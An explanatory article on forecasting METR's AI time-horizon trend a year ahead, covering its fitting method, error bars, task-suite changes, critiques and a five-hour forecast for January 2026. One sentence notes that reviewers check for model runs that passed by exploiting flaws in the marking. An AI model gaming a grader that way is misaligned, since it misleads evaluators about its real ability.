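# Can exponential trends in AI capability be projected reliably a year ahead?

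## What is being projected, and what would count as reliable

Several measures of what artificial intelligence (AI) systems can do have grown roughly exponentially in recent years, multiplying by about the same factor in each equal period. The simplest way to forecast AI is to extend such a curve. A year is a natural forecast length because it is long enough to matter for planning and short enough that anyone can soon check the forecast.

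The best-known of these curves comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit of about 30 people, founded in 2023 by staff who left another AI safety organisation. Private philanthropies provide most of its funding, and the large AI companies give it free computing credits but no money, according to a New York Times article that The Indian Express republished. The article says Wall Street investors study the chart closely for signs that the AI boom is fading or speeding up.

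### The time horizon

METR's chart plots each model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes with a stated probability. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human takes to do the task. The usual probability is 50%, and a horizon quoted without a percentage is a 50% horizon.

In one test task, for example, the solver receives example files and has to write a Python script that converts data from one format to another, working out the conversion rules from the examples. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which set out the method, lists this task at 56 minutes of human work. A model with a 56-minute horizon succeeds at about half of the tasks of that length, more of the shorter ones and fewer of the longer ones. The same collection includes a three-second question about which of four files is a shell script,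 and an eight-hour job that involves rewriting parts of a trade-simulation tool for graphics chips to make it faster.

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) focuses on task length because AI agents seem to fail more from losing track of what they are doing over many steps than from lacking the skill for any single step.

A model's horizon is measured by how long tasks take a skilled professional who is new to the project, so a model with an eight-hour horizon need not run for eight hours. Familiarity with the project matters a good deal. On a small set of METR's own software fixes, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The 50% success threshold is also modest. Horizons at 80% success are four to six times shorter, so a model with a five-hour horizon at 50% would have an 80% horizon of roughly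 50 to 75 minutes. The two horizons have grown at almost the same pace, so the choice of percentage changes the level of a forecast much more than its slope.

### Doublings, and what they do in a year

Kwa and colleagues put the horizon of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, at 2 seconds and that of o3, from 2025, at 110 minutes, a rise of about 3,300-fold, or between eleven and twelve doublings. METR's chart uses a logarithmic scale, on which each equal step upwards multiplies the value by the same number, because on an ordinary axis all the early models would lie flat along the bottom. Exponential growth then appears as a straight line, which a casual viewer can easily mistake for steady, unhurried progress.

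The slope of the line gives the doubling time, the time a quantity takes to double at its fitted rate of growth. For a forecast twelve months out, the more telling number is the year-ahead factor, which is how many times larger the quantity should be after a year:

year-ahead factor = 2^(365 / doubling time in days)

When METR revised its estimates in January 2026, it reported three doubling times, each from a fit with a different start date. They are close to the round figures people quote.

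| Doubling time | Year-ahead factor | A one-hour horizon becomes | Nearest METR estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3 | 3.3 hours | 196 days (models since 2019) |
| 4 months | 8 | 8 hours | 131 days (models since 2023) |
| 3 months | 16 | 16 hours | 89 days (models since 2024) |

The faster the growth, the more a one-year projection depends on an accurate doubling time. In the lower rows, shortening the doubling time from four months to three doubles the forecast.

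### Whose value, on which test

A forecast also needs a rule about which models count. The frontier is the best value reached by any publicly released model up to a given date. It stays flat until a company releases a model that beats the record, so the smooth trend line runs through a series of steps, some of which can be large. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that the estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was twice that of the previous leader, which had come out only two months earlier. For two forecasts dated a few weeks apart, on either side of such a release, the frontier would differ by a factor of two.

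METR may also measure a model some time after its release, or never, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it posts new values. In a forecast, "by January" therefore has to mean released by January. Otherwise, whether the forecast comes true would depend on METR's workload.

Then there is the test itself. METR has used three collections of tasks:

- TH1, of March 2025, had 170 tasks, which ran from one second to 30 hours of human work.
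- TH1.1, of January 2026, had 228, and more than doubled the number that take a person eight hours or longer, from 14 to 31.
- TH2, of November 2026, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, introduced, added far longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

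The third collection followed the second within a year because models were outgrowing it. In a progress report for February 2026, METR (2026) called TH1.1 nearly saturated, meaning that models solved so much of it that it would soon stop distinguishing stronger models from weaker ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays press reports that the doubling time on the new tasks is about 3.6 months, but cautions that most of the human times behind this figure are estimates. That pace would mean a tenfold rise in a year.

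Horizons measured on different task suites are not directly comparable. GPT-5 had a horizon of 138 minutes on TH1 and 214 minutes on TH1.1, while one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. METR attributes such shifts mainly to the change of tasks and to random noise between runs. A later correction to the statistical model, which METR (2026) explained in March of that year, lowered the values of recent models by up to 20%. If a forecast gives a horizon in hours without naming the suite, people can disagree about whether it came true.

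The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a useful second measure because it does not depend on METR's tasks alone. Epoch AI, a research organisation, uses a statistical method to combine results from many benchmarks (fixed sets of test problems) into a single score for each model. The trend in this score is a straight line, so projecting it means adding points each year, whereas projecting the horizon means multiplying. Epoch estimates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's estimate, from an internal version of the index, is 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) on the Russian technology site iXBT.

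A linear rise in ECI points may describe the same trend as an exponential rise in METR's 80% horizon. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, passes on a rule of thumb that about five ECI points correspond to one doubling of that horizon among the models METR has measured. At 14 points a year, that comes to 2.8 doublings, or a factor of 7 over the year. The doubling time is about 130 days, almost exactly METR's own figure for models since 2023. This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears because the rule comes from METR's data. Naam argues that these charts badly overstate what AI does in real work, which is a separate issue from whether the measured trend will continue.

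### Three claims that people run together

There is good evidence for "AI capability is growing exponentially" as a statement about the past. Kwa and colleagues regressed the logarithm of the horizon on release date and found a doubling every 207 days from 2019 to 2025. Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, told The New York Times that her team had not expected "such a clear trend and such a straight line". The points lie close to a line even if one objects to the tasks.

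The same words can also mean that the growth will go on. No amount of past data can establish this by itself, and Barnes said in the same interview that she was not sure how long the line would continue. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about AI, grants for the sake of argument that METR drew its graph carefully, but objects that nobody knows whether the curves will keep going. His objection concerns future growth rather than the fit to past data, so defending the chart's past accuracy does not answer it.

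A forecast that a particular value will arrive by a particular date is a stronger claim still. Even someone who is certain that exponential growth will continue has to choose a starting value, a growth rate, a task suite and a success percentage, and any of these can be wrong. METR's doubling times of 131 and 89 days come from the same measurements, fitted from different starting years, and they give year-ahead growth factors of 6.9 and 17. The spread widens over longer periods. When Kwa and colleagues extended their trend to a horizon of one working month (167 hours), they got dates from mid-2028 to mid-2031, before allowing for any change in the trend itself. The blogger Zvi similarly argues in *Quickly, There's No Time* that small changes in how fast things accelerate make dramatic differences to when more drastic milestones arrive.

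A forecast for a particular date can be correct even if growth does not continue at the fitted rate. A forecaster who starts from too high a value and assumes too slow a rate may still get the right number because the two errors cancel. One correct forecast is therefore weak evidence for the method.

One such dated claim, made about a year ahead, was that frontier models would reach a five-hour time horizon by January 2026. Did the data available then justify that figure, with a realistic margin of error, or would a much simpler guess have worked as well?

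### Three standards for "reliable"

Under the interval standard, the forecaster states a range and a probability beforehand, and the result has to fall inside the range. This is the fairest test of whether forecasters can judge their own uncertainty, but they can pass it easily by making the range wide enough. Lee notes that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 (the range of values compatible with the data under the fitted model) runs from 5 to 66 hours. That is a thirteenfold spread for a model METR had already tested, and a forecast for an untested model a year away should be even less certain. A forecaster who gives 80% ranges should miss one time in five, so the standard is only useful over a series of forecasts.

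The factor-of-two standard applies to the central forecast, the number in the middle of the range. The result must fall between half and twice that number, so a forecast of five hours allows results from two and a half to ten hours. A ratio suits a quantity that grows by multiplication, and a forecast that misses by a factor of two is one doubling time early or late.

The measurements hardly support a tolerance tighter than a factor of two for the level of the horizon. METR's interval for GPT-5 on TH1.1 runs from 117 to 480 minutes around an estimate of 214, which is close to a factor of two each way. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis of METR's data, finds that a systematic error in the human times, as large as the usual spread between people, would shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed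 by less than 10% in every variant of that analysis. Kwa and colleagues explain that slopes hold up better than levels because errors are highly correlated between models, since a batch of unusually easy or hard tasks raises or lowers all the models' horizons together. When the starting value and the result come from the same suite, much of the error cancels, so there is a case for a stricter test.

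The standard allows a wide range of growth rates. A forecaster who assumes a four-month doubling time predicts an eightfold rise over the year, and passes if the true rise is between fourfold and sixteenfold, which corresponds to doubling times of three to six months. Under Naam's rule of thumb, the same margin is about five points on the ECI, or about four months of growth at Epoch's rate.

Because of that leniency, the projection must also be compared with simple rivals. Under the rival standard, it must land closer to the result, as a ratio, than forecasts that need no judgement. One rival is "no change", which puts next year's frontier where today's is. This forecast is far off in any year of rapid growth, so beating it shows only that the curve went up. The older, slower rate, a doubling every seven months, is harder to beat. It was a plausible forecast in 2025 because the fit since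 2019 supported it, but o3 was far enough above the line for Kwa and colleagues to suggest that growth since 2024 might be faster. A forecaster had to decide whether to trust all six years of data or only the latest part.

Suppose that forecaster chose the faster rate and projected an eightfold rise, and the frontier then rose fivefold. The forecast would be too high by a factor of 1.6. The seven-month rate, which ignores the recent data, would have projected a 3.3-fold rise, too low by a factor of 1.5. The faster projection therefore meets the factor-of-two standard but narrowly fails the other, because the seven-month projection was slightly closer.

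## How the trend line is fitted, and how uncertain it is

Forecasters choose between doubling times of four and seven months, both of which come from the same two-stage calculation. METR first condenses each model's passes and failures on the test tasks into one number, the time horizon, and then fits a trend line to those horizons. Some errors change one model's horizon but barely affect the trend line, while others change the line's slope.

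### Timing the humans

The TH1 suite combined three collections of tasks. HCAST supplied 97 tasks, mostly in software, cybersecurity and machine learning, that take a person between one minute and 30 hours. RE-Bench supplied seven research-engineering problems, which METR rates at eight hours each, and SWAA supplied 66 single-step questions that take one to 30 seconds. METR wrote the short questions to make the trend line more stable. An early trend line fitted without them began in 2023 and gave a doubling time of about six months, or about three months from the 2024 models alone. Kwa and colleagues considered it too unstable to extrapolate. GPT-3 failed every task in the longer collections, but it and GPT-2 can answer some of the short questions, so adding SWAA let METR extend the line back to 2019.

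Skilled contractors supplied most of the times for the longer tasks, and METR's own staff supplied those for the SWAA questions. Together they made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, which averages on a logarithmic scale so that one very slow person does not dominate. An ordinary average would raise the times by about 25%, according to Thomas Kwa's January 2026 METR note on the method's limitations. METR had no usable human time for 21 of the HCAST tasks, so its researchers estimated one for each.

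Kwa and colleagues left out failed attempts when they calculated task lengths from contractors' times. On HCAST and RE-Bench, only 286 of 558 attempts succeeded. They dropped the failures because many had little to do with the task itself, since the pay scheme rewarded contractors for guessing quickly or giving up and moving on to something easier. They concede that this makes tasks look shorter than they are, especially long ones, where the success rate was often below half. They also computed a horizon for the contractors, using the same method as for the models. It was about 1.5 hours, although METR paid people to spend up to eight hours on a task. ErnestScribbler found that including the failed attempts raises the models' horizons by 28 to 47%.

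### From passes and failures to a horizon

Each model then attempts every task several times. Kwa and colleagues used eight runs per task, and METR's current procedure uses six. A program marks each run as a pass or a fail, and reviewers look for runs in which the model passed by exploiting a flaw in the marking. Some tasks have a graded score, which METR converts to pass or fail with a threshold set at human performance. This conversion has a large effect on individual models' horizons. With partial credit, the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have been nearly two hours instead of about one. Kwa and colleagues rejected partial credit for their main result because it is easier for a model to average half marks than to match human performance in half of its runs.

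For each model separately, METR fits a curve that links the chance of success to the length of the task:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the probability of success and t is the human time for the task. The fit chooses h and β for each model so that the observed passes and failures become as probable as possible. This is a logistic regression. The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and it gives exactly one half at zero. When a task's length equals h, the two logarithms cancel, so h is the 50% horizon. The other number, β, sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Solving the same equation for a success rate of 80% gives

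80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

If β is 1, the odds of success are h divided by t. A model with a one-hour horizon would then pass 80% of 15-minute tasks, two thirds of half-hour tasks, a third of two-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. METR's 50% horizons are four to six times as long as its 80% horizons, which corresponds to a β between about 0.8 and 1.

The 50% and 80% horizons are both read from the same curve, so the 80% figure is not an independent check on the 50% figure. As Kwa points out in a January note for METR, this means a model's 80% horizon can get shorter when the model improves at very hard tasks, because the extra successes make the whole curve shallower.

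Many tasks are variants of one another, so METR groups them into about 80 families and weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size. A family of 16 variants counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

A model with a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length tends to pass some of them every time and fail others every time. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always passed about a third, always failed about a third and had mixed results on the rest, according to METR. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a reanalysis by two Berkeley statisticians, found the same pattern across 26 models. All of a model's runs at a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases, whereas a close variant of METR's formula predicts about 60%. Repeating a task therefore adds little information, and the number of different tasks limits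 precision.

This variety also affects how to define an 80% horizon. In the discussion of Moss (2026), *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a statistician who works with METR agreed that the right calculation is the "marginal" one, which averages over the easy and hard tasks of a given length.

### The line and its error bars

In the second stage each frontier model contributes one point, and METR fits the line by ordinary least squares:

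log₂(horizon) = a + b × release date

If dates are measured in days, the doubling time is 1/b days. The first stage doesn't use release dates, as Nguyen and Fithian stress, so nothing in the success formula makes horizons grow over time.

Kwa and colleagues gave their 207-day doubling time a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. At that rate, the horizon grows by a factor of 3.4 in a year, with a range of 2.9 to 4.6. The interval comes from a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the existing data. A program draws task families at random from the original list, with repeats allowed, until it has as many as before. It does the same with the tasks in each family and the runs of each task, so some tasks appear more than once and others drop out. Then it recalculates every horizon and refits the line. The interval is the middle 95% of the results from 10,000 rounds.

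The procedure shows how different the answer might have been with another batch of tasks of the same kind. That difference can be large for a single model. METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Kwa wrote in METR's January note that he could not tell whether the true value was 3.5 hours or 6.5 hours. He considers it pointless to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the last one. The interval for the slope is much narrower because the models' errors are correlated.

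The bootstrap uses the same models every time, and the original fit had only 12 on the frontier, seven of them from 2024 and 2025. It also treats the human times as exact, assumes a logistic curve, and resamples only from the kinds of task that METR chose to write. In a separate sensitivity analysis, Kwa and colleagues varied the set of models, the weighting and the human times, one source of error at a time, and growth much slower than a doubling every eight months remained improbable. They added that real forecasts would have larger errors than this analysis implies, because the trend itself may change.

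### What happened when METR changed the tasks

The move from TH1 to TH1.1 in January 2026 was an unplanned test of these error bars. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 that were confusing, easy to cheat or wrongly scored, and revised the definition or human completion time of 53 others. It then remeasured 14 models. It also switched the software that runs the tests, but this made little difference. On the new tasks, o3 had a horizon of 116 minutes with the old software and 119 with the new.

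| Models in the fit | Doubling time, TH1 | Doubling time, TH1.1 | Year-ahead factor, TH1 → TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days | 3.6 → 3.6 |
| since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) | 4.6 → 6.9 |
| since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 10 → 17 |

The trend line for the long series did not move, partly because METR did not test GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the new tasks, so both versions of the series use the same three old values. Those points lie years before most of the others and hold the left end of the line in place. In the series since 2023, two versions of GPT-4 form the left end. Their horizons fell by 35% and 57% on the new tasks, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%, which made the line steeper.

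The models had not changed. METR says the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty and so produce a slightly different trend.

The new doubling times lie within the old confidence intervals, but METR warns against taking much reassurance from this. The intervals reflect how much the results might vary with an entirely new set of tasks, whereas 155 of the 228 tasks in TH1.1 were carried over from TH1, so a wholly new suite could move the slope further.

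The long tasks added in TH1.1 made the newest estimates more precise. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate on TH1 to 2.3 times on TH1.1. However, METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in TH1.1, compared with 6 of 14 in TH1. The top of the scale, where the frontier models now are, therefore depends mostly on informed guesses about how long the tasks would take people.

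### Errors in the human times

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), a note by Alexander Barry, roughly estimates the errors in those guesses by comparing tasks with several measurements. About 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four.

If such errors are independent, they do little harm to the trend. When ErnestScribbler carried the uncertainty in human times through the whole calculation, the intervals for individual models widened by only 14%. But errors that depend on the length of the task can distort the doubling time. Kwa and colleagues encountered this problem when they applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of real issues from open-source software projects, where the human times were annotators' estimates of how long a fix should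 take. The doubling time came out at around 70 days, about half the 143 days measured for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. The team then timed contractors on four issues labelled "under 15 minutes", and they took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. The annotators had underestimated how long the easy issues would take. This lowered the horizons of weaker models but barely changed those of stronger ones, so the line became too steep.

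METR's Tom Cunningham has raised the same concern about long tasks. If the estimates for them are systematically too high or too low, METR may be misjudging how much progress accelerated in 2025. Kwa replies in METR's January note that the tasks span a factor of about 10,000 in length, so even an error that grows with length would barely change the doubling time. That answer is convincing for the series since 2019, but much less so for a line fitted only to the models of the past two years, whose horizons cover a small part of that range.

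Nobody knows which way the long tasks are wrong. Throwing away failed attempts makes them look too short. Barry's note describes an opposite effect: among noisy measurements, the tasks that look longest are disproportionately those whose times came out too high. He tried two ways of estimating the damage:

- Treating every task above eight hours as an eight-hour task lowered recent horizons by 10 to 15%.
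- Adding extra noise to the human times, recording how much the horizons grew, and extrapolating back to no noise at all cut the value for Claude Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes.

The second result is shaky, as Barry says. Adding about as much noise as the data already contain sometimes left the horizon unchanged and sometimes raised it by 150%. The correction hardly changed the horizons of models before Claude Opus 4.5, so it would flatten the recent part of the line. Its effect on the series since 2023 would still be modest. The horizon doubled nearly eight times between the first GPT-4 (3.5 minutes) and Claude Opus 4.6 (12 hours). Cutting Opus 4.6's horizon by 36% would remove about two thirds of a doubling and lengthen the average doubling time between the two models by about 9%.

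In long forecasts, errors in the trend line's level matter far less than errors in its slope. Kwa and colleagues worked this out for o1, which had a horizon of 39 minutes. At the old pace, it would take 4.8 years from o1's release to reach a one-month horizon. If o1's true horizon were half as long, that date would be 0.6 years later, but if the doubling time were twice as long, it would be 4.8 years later. In a one-year forecast, the two kinds of error matter more equally. A starting value that is wrong by a factor of two can make the forecast wrong by a factor of two, while the switch from a 165-day to a 131-day doubling time changes the result by a factor of 1.5.

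### The correction of March 2026

On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in the first stage of its calculation. Its software had used regularisation, a common technique that penalises extreme parameter values to stop a model from fitting noise. METR had applied the penalty to β, the steepness of the success curve, and had set it so high that every curve was a little too shallow.

For a strong model, most of the tasks lie in the region where it usually succeeds. A curve that falls too gently from there reaches 50% at too long a task length, so the horizon comes out too long. For weak models, the horizon comes out too short. The mistake therefore made the trend line slightly too steep. It also made the 80% horizons too short for nearly all models. Removing the penalty changed recent 50% horizons more than older ones. The largest cut to a recent horizon was 20%, which is a third of a doubling,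 or about six weeks of progress at the TH1.1 pace.

The mistake led Barry to test how much the results depend on the shape of the curve. In one experiment he altered the record of Claude Opus 4.6 so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered record was strictly better than the real one. Under a logistic curve, a model this strong should almost never fail trivial tasks, so a few careless failures there make the fitted curve shallower and the 50% horizon too long. With those failures removed, the curve was steeper, and the 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours.

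Barry also tried eleven other curves and fitting methods on the same data. The reasonable ones gave time horizons for Claude Opus 4.6 that differed by a factor of about 1.5 at 50% success and about 2 at 80%, and most lowered the 50% horizon. He compared the methods by fitting each to all task families but one and predicting a model's results on the family he had left out. A logistic curve with a single steepness shared by all models predicted best. Nearly all the alternatives stayed within METR's published intervals, partly because those intervals are wide.

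### Fourteen tasks for a year of progress

In December 2025 the machine-learning researcher Shashwat Goel objected that people were drawing large conclusions from very few tasks. The time horizons of frontier models rose through the range from one to four hours during 2025, and TH1 had only 14 tasks of that length. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed around 60% of the tasks between one and two hours but none of the roughly six tasks between two and four hours, which were mostly cybersecurity puzzles. The fitted curve smoothed over this sharp drop and gave a horizon of just under an hour.

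Goel also pointed out that the task topics are public. A company could train its models on similar problems, perhaps without meaning to influence the chart, and solving one or two more tasks in a range with so few would raise the horizon noticeably. He also suspected that the logistic formula produces the exponential trend almost automatically, because he could recover the trend from each model's overall accuracy without looking at individual tasks.

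The suspicion about the formula is the weakest of these. A METR researcher, speaking personally, answered that many other curves give the same exponential trend, and Barry's comparison also found that the choice of curve has limited effects on the horizons. Recovering the trend from overall accuracy shows that the horizon is largely accuracy converted into minutes, but it does not explain why accuracy rose at that pace.

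METR more or less agrees that there are too few tasks. A co-author on the original paper, replying to *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, said that the team made only as many tasks as it needed for acceptable error bars. A metric in human hours is easy to understand but needs a lot of data. Kwa added in METR's January note that the suite was large enough at first, but that its size was becoming a problem as tasks longer than two hours ran short.

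Barry's note contains a partial test of the worry about training. About 15% of the tasks in TH1.1 are fully public, and for most models, leaving them out changes the 50% horizon by 5 to 10%. For Claude Opus 4.6, it cuts the horizon by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the difference comes from a handful of RE-Bench problems. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded every time on one of them, where the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5, had never succeeded. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR thinks the new model is simply good at this type of optimisation problem. That may well be right, but the result supports Goel's arithmetic, because so few tasks added almost five hours to the horizon. The test also cannot rule out training on problems that resemble the private ones.

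Goel's criticism is strong for single models in 2025, and GPT-5's 55% rise between suites is the kind of shift we would expect if it is right. The trend line fitted from 2019 is less vulnerable because it covers more than eleven doublings, so an error of half a doubling near one end changes its slope only a little. A line fitted from 2024 covers far fewer doublings, so the same error would change its slope more, and many of its points lie in the range Goel criticized.

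### Equal ratios of time, unequal steps in ability

METR's formula assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. It sets a task's difficulty equal to the logarithm of its human time and estimates only the models' abilities. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on the 228 tasks of TH1.1 using item response theory, a set of methods from educational testing that estimates each question's difficulty and each pupil's ability together, from the pattern of right and wrong answers. They estimated each task's difficulty from the models' results, then fitted a spline, a smooth curve made of joined pieces, to describe how that difficulty varies with human time.

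Difficulty rises roughly in line with the logarithm of time over most of the range, but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

Overhead in the human completion times may explain part of the flat stretch. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 human attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent a quarter to three quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Human time that consists largely of such overhead is a poor measure of a task's difficulty.

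*BRIDGE* (2026), which separately applied item response theory to METR's data, reports a strong straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human time, with an R² of 0.81 (1 would be a perfect fit). This is compatible with the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found. There are almost 17 doublings from one second to 30 hours, and the flat stretch covers about four of them, so a straight line can fit the whole range well and still be wrong in the middle. Nguyen and Fithian also find that human time predicts difficulty well overall.

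Nguyen and Fithian's re-estimate changes some individual horizons a lot. It most affects six GPT-4-era models with METR horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and some of the new values fall outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest models, the old and new success curves nearly coincide. Nguyen and Fithian checked their approach by predicting results on task families left out of the fit, and it did better than the shared-steepness version of METR's method on all 12 of their scores. The advantage is clearest when they pool all the models, but for most individual models it is too small to distinguish from noise.

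The slope of METR's trend line is more reliable than the individual values. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. When they rescaled their ability scores to match METR's units, the scores were almost identical to METR's published horizons (R² = 0.996), and closer to them than their own re-estimated horizons were. METR's line can therefore be read as a record of steadily growing ability, even where its values in minutes are doubtful. The shorter series are less secure, because a line that starts in 2023 or 2024 starts in the flat stretch, and the growth rate since then depends on whether one measures ability or minutes.

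METR considered more flexible curves before this paper appeared. Kwa wrote in January that a spline would be better in principle, but that METR had too few tasks to fit many more parameters and wanted a method people could follow. METR also has to run about 300,000 logistic fits to produce its intervals. In March, Barry fitted a separate spline to each model and got no improvement. Nguyen and Fithian's version probably does better because all the models share one curve, so the added flexibility requires few extra parameters.

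Their finding makes it harder to project beyond the tested range. METR's suite stopped at 30 hours when they analysed it, and there is no reason to expect difficulty to keep rising evenly with the logarithm of time after that. If the relation flattens again, a small gain in ability will produce a large jump in the horizon. If it steepens, the horizon will grow more slowly even though the models improve as fast as before. The longer tasks that Kinniment and colleagues added in TH2 extend into that range, and a forecast in hours now depends on how difficulty rises with time there.

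## From a fitted line to a date: five hours by January 2026

A trend line describes models that already exist. To get a forecast from it, a forecaster takes a starting horizon and lets it grow at the fitted rate until the target date:

forecast horizon = starting horizon × 2^(days ahead / doubling time in days)

The obvious starting point for the five-hour projection is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had the longest measured horizon, 59 minutes, when METR published its method in March 2025. Anthropic released the model on 24 February 2025, 311 days before 1 January 2026.

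METR's long-run doubling time was then 212 days, or seven months. At that rate, the horizon would double about one and a half times in 311 days, growing from 59 minutes to 2.7 hours. If it doubled every four months, it would reach 5.8 hours. Reaching five hours requires a 5.1-fold increase, or 2.35 doublings, which means one doubling every 133 days.

The faster growth of the newest models therefore implied a horizon of roughly five hours. Someone who gave equal weight to every model since 2019 would have forecast less than three hours. The forecast also covers a little less than a year, because METR published no horizons before March 2025. Starting from an earlier model barely changes the growth rate needed. OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, had a horizon of 39 minutes, and reaching five hours in 13 months also requires a doubling about every 4.4 months.

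### Which years to fit

METR's early results already contained very different growth rates. The table applies each one to the same starting value.

| Models in the fit | Doubling time | Horizon on 1 January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | 212 days (171–249) | 2.7 hours (2.3–3.5) |
| 2023 to early 2025, without the SWAA questions | 191 days | 3.0 hours |
| 2024 only, first version of the paper | 104 days | 7.8 hours |
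| 2024 only, later version by Kwa and colleagues | 143 days | 4.4 hours |

One version of the 2024 fit gives a result above five hours and the other a result below it. METR changed its estimate for 2024 by more than a third between versions of the same paper, while its long-run estimate changed only from 212 days to 207.

This is what one should expect from a short window. In a simple regression, the standard error of the slope is

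s / √Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²

where s is the typical distance of the models from the line, in doublings, xᵢ is each model's release date and x̄ is the average of those dates. The sum under the root is large when there are many models and their dates are far apart. If companies release models at a steady pace, halving the window halves the number of models and also halves the distances between dates. The sum falls to an eighth, and the slope becomes 2.8 times as uncertain.

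*You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a critique of the chart, makes the same point with two models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, was clearly more capable than GPT-4, from March 2023, yet METR's confidence intervals for the two overlap substantially. The critique accepts that the trend is visible over several years but argues that the measurements are too noisy to show it over shorter periods.

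The choice between METR's TH1 and TH1.1 values can change which trend the data support. Between the releases of OpenAI's o3 in April 2025 and GPT-5 in August 2025, the horizon on TH1 rose from 94 to 138 minutes, a doubling time of about 200 days, which supports the old trend. On TH1.1 it rose from 121 to 214 minutes, a doubling time of about 140 days, which supports the new one.

A long window gives a more precise estimate of the growth rate, but only if that rate stayed the same throughout. If growth sped up in 2024, the older models pull the estimate towards a pace that no longer applies, and adding more old data makes this worse. In March 2025 there was some evidence of a speed-up, as both o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet lay above the long-run line. METR found the gap hard to tell from noise, although it remained when the team scored tasks with partial credit. Only six models dated from 2024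 or later, and METR said it had much less confidence in the trend fitted to them.

METR also tested the long window by fitting a line to only the longer tasks and models since 2023, then extending it back in time. The line passed close to the models of 2019 to 2022, and its slope was within 11% of the long-run slope. This is decent evidence that the rate was steady up to 2024. It cannot show whether the rate changed after that, because the models that suggested a change were few and recent.

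By October 2025, traders in *Will the METR long-horizons have a >6 month doubling time*, a play-money market on the prediction site Manifold, expected at least a temporary slowdown. They gave an 84% chance that the doubling time would exceed six months for a spell of at least four months before 2026. This is only weak evidence that they were betting on the old trend, because the frontier moves in steps, so slow spells of a few months will occur even if the underlying growth is fast.

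In March 2025, neither window was clearly right. A forecaster could reasonably have given about equal weight to doubling times of seven and four months, which lead to forecasts of 2.7 and 5.8 hours, and used their geometric mean of about four hours as the central forecast. A forecast of five hours gave more weight to the recent models.

### Starting from the line or from the record

A projection can start from the latest record or from the fitted line's value on the same date. The two differ whenever the record lies above or below the line.

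A projection depends on whether it starts from the fitted line or from the latest record. METR's TH1 values include GPT-4 (5.4 minutes, March 2023), its November 2023 version (8.5 minutes), GPT-4o (9.2 minutes, May 2024), o1 (39 minutes) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (59 minutes). A straight line through the logarithms of these five horizons gives a doubling time of 206 days. On the day Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the line is at 45 minutes. Extending it to 1 January 2026 gives 2.1 hours, but starting from that model's measured 59 minutes with the same slope gives 2.8 hours.

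The argument for starting from the fitted line is that a record score tends to reflect both a better model and a test that happened to suit it. A forecast that starts from that score carries the luck forward in full. The interval for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on TH1 ran from 28 to 94 minutes. The five-hour projection assumes 5.1-fold growth, which would turn that interval into 2.4 to 8 hours.

On the other hand, a model that is really ahead of the line does not fall back to it. The frontier is the best value so far, so it cannot decline, and a forecast from the line can start below a level that models have already reached. If the growth rate has risen, the line will lag further behind with each release. Starting from the record is better when several recent models in a row lie above the line, as o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did. If only one does, a starting point between the line and the record is more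 sensible.

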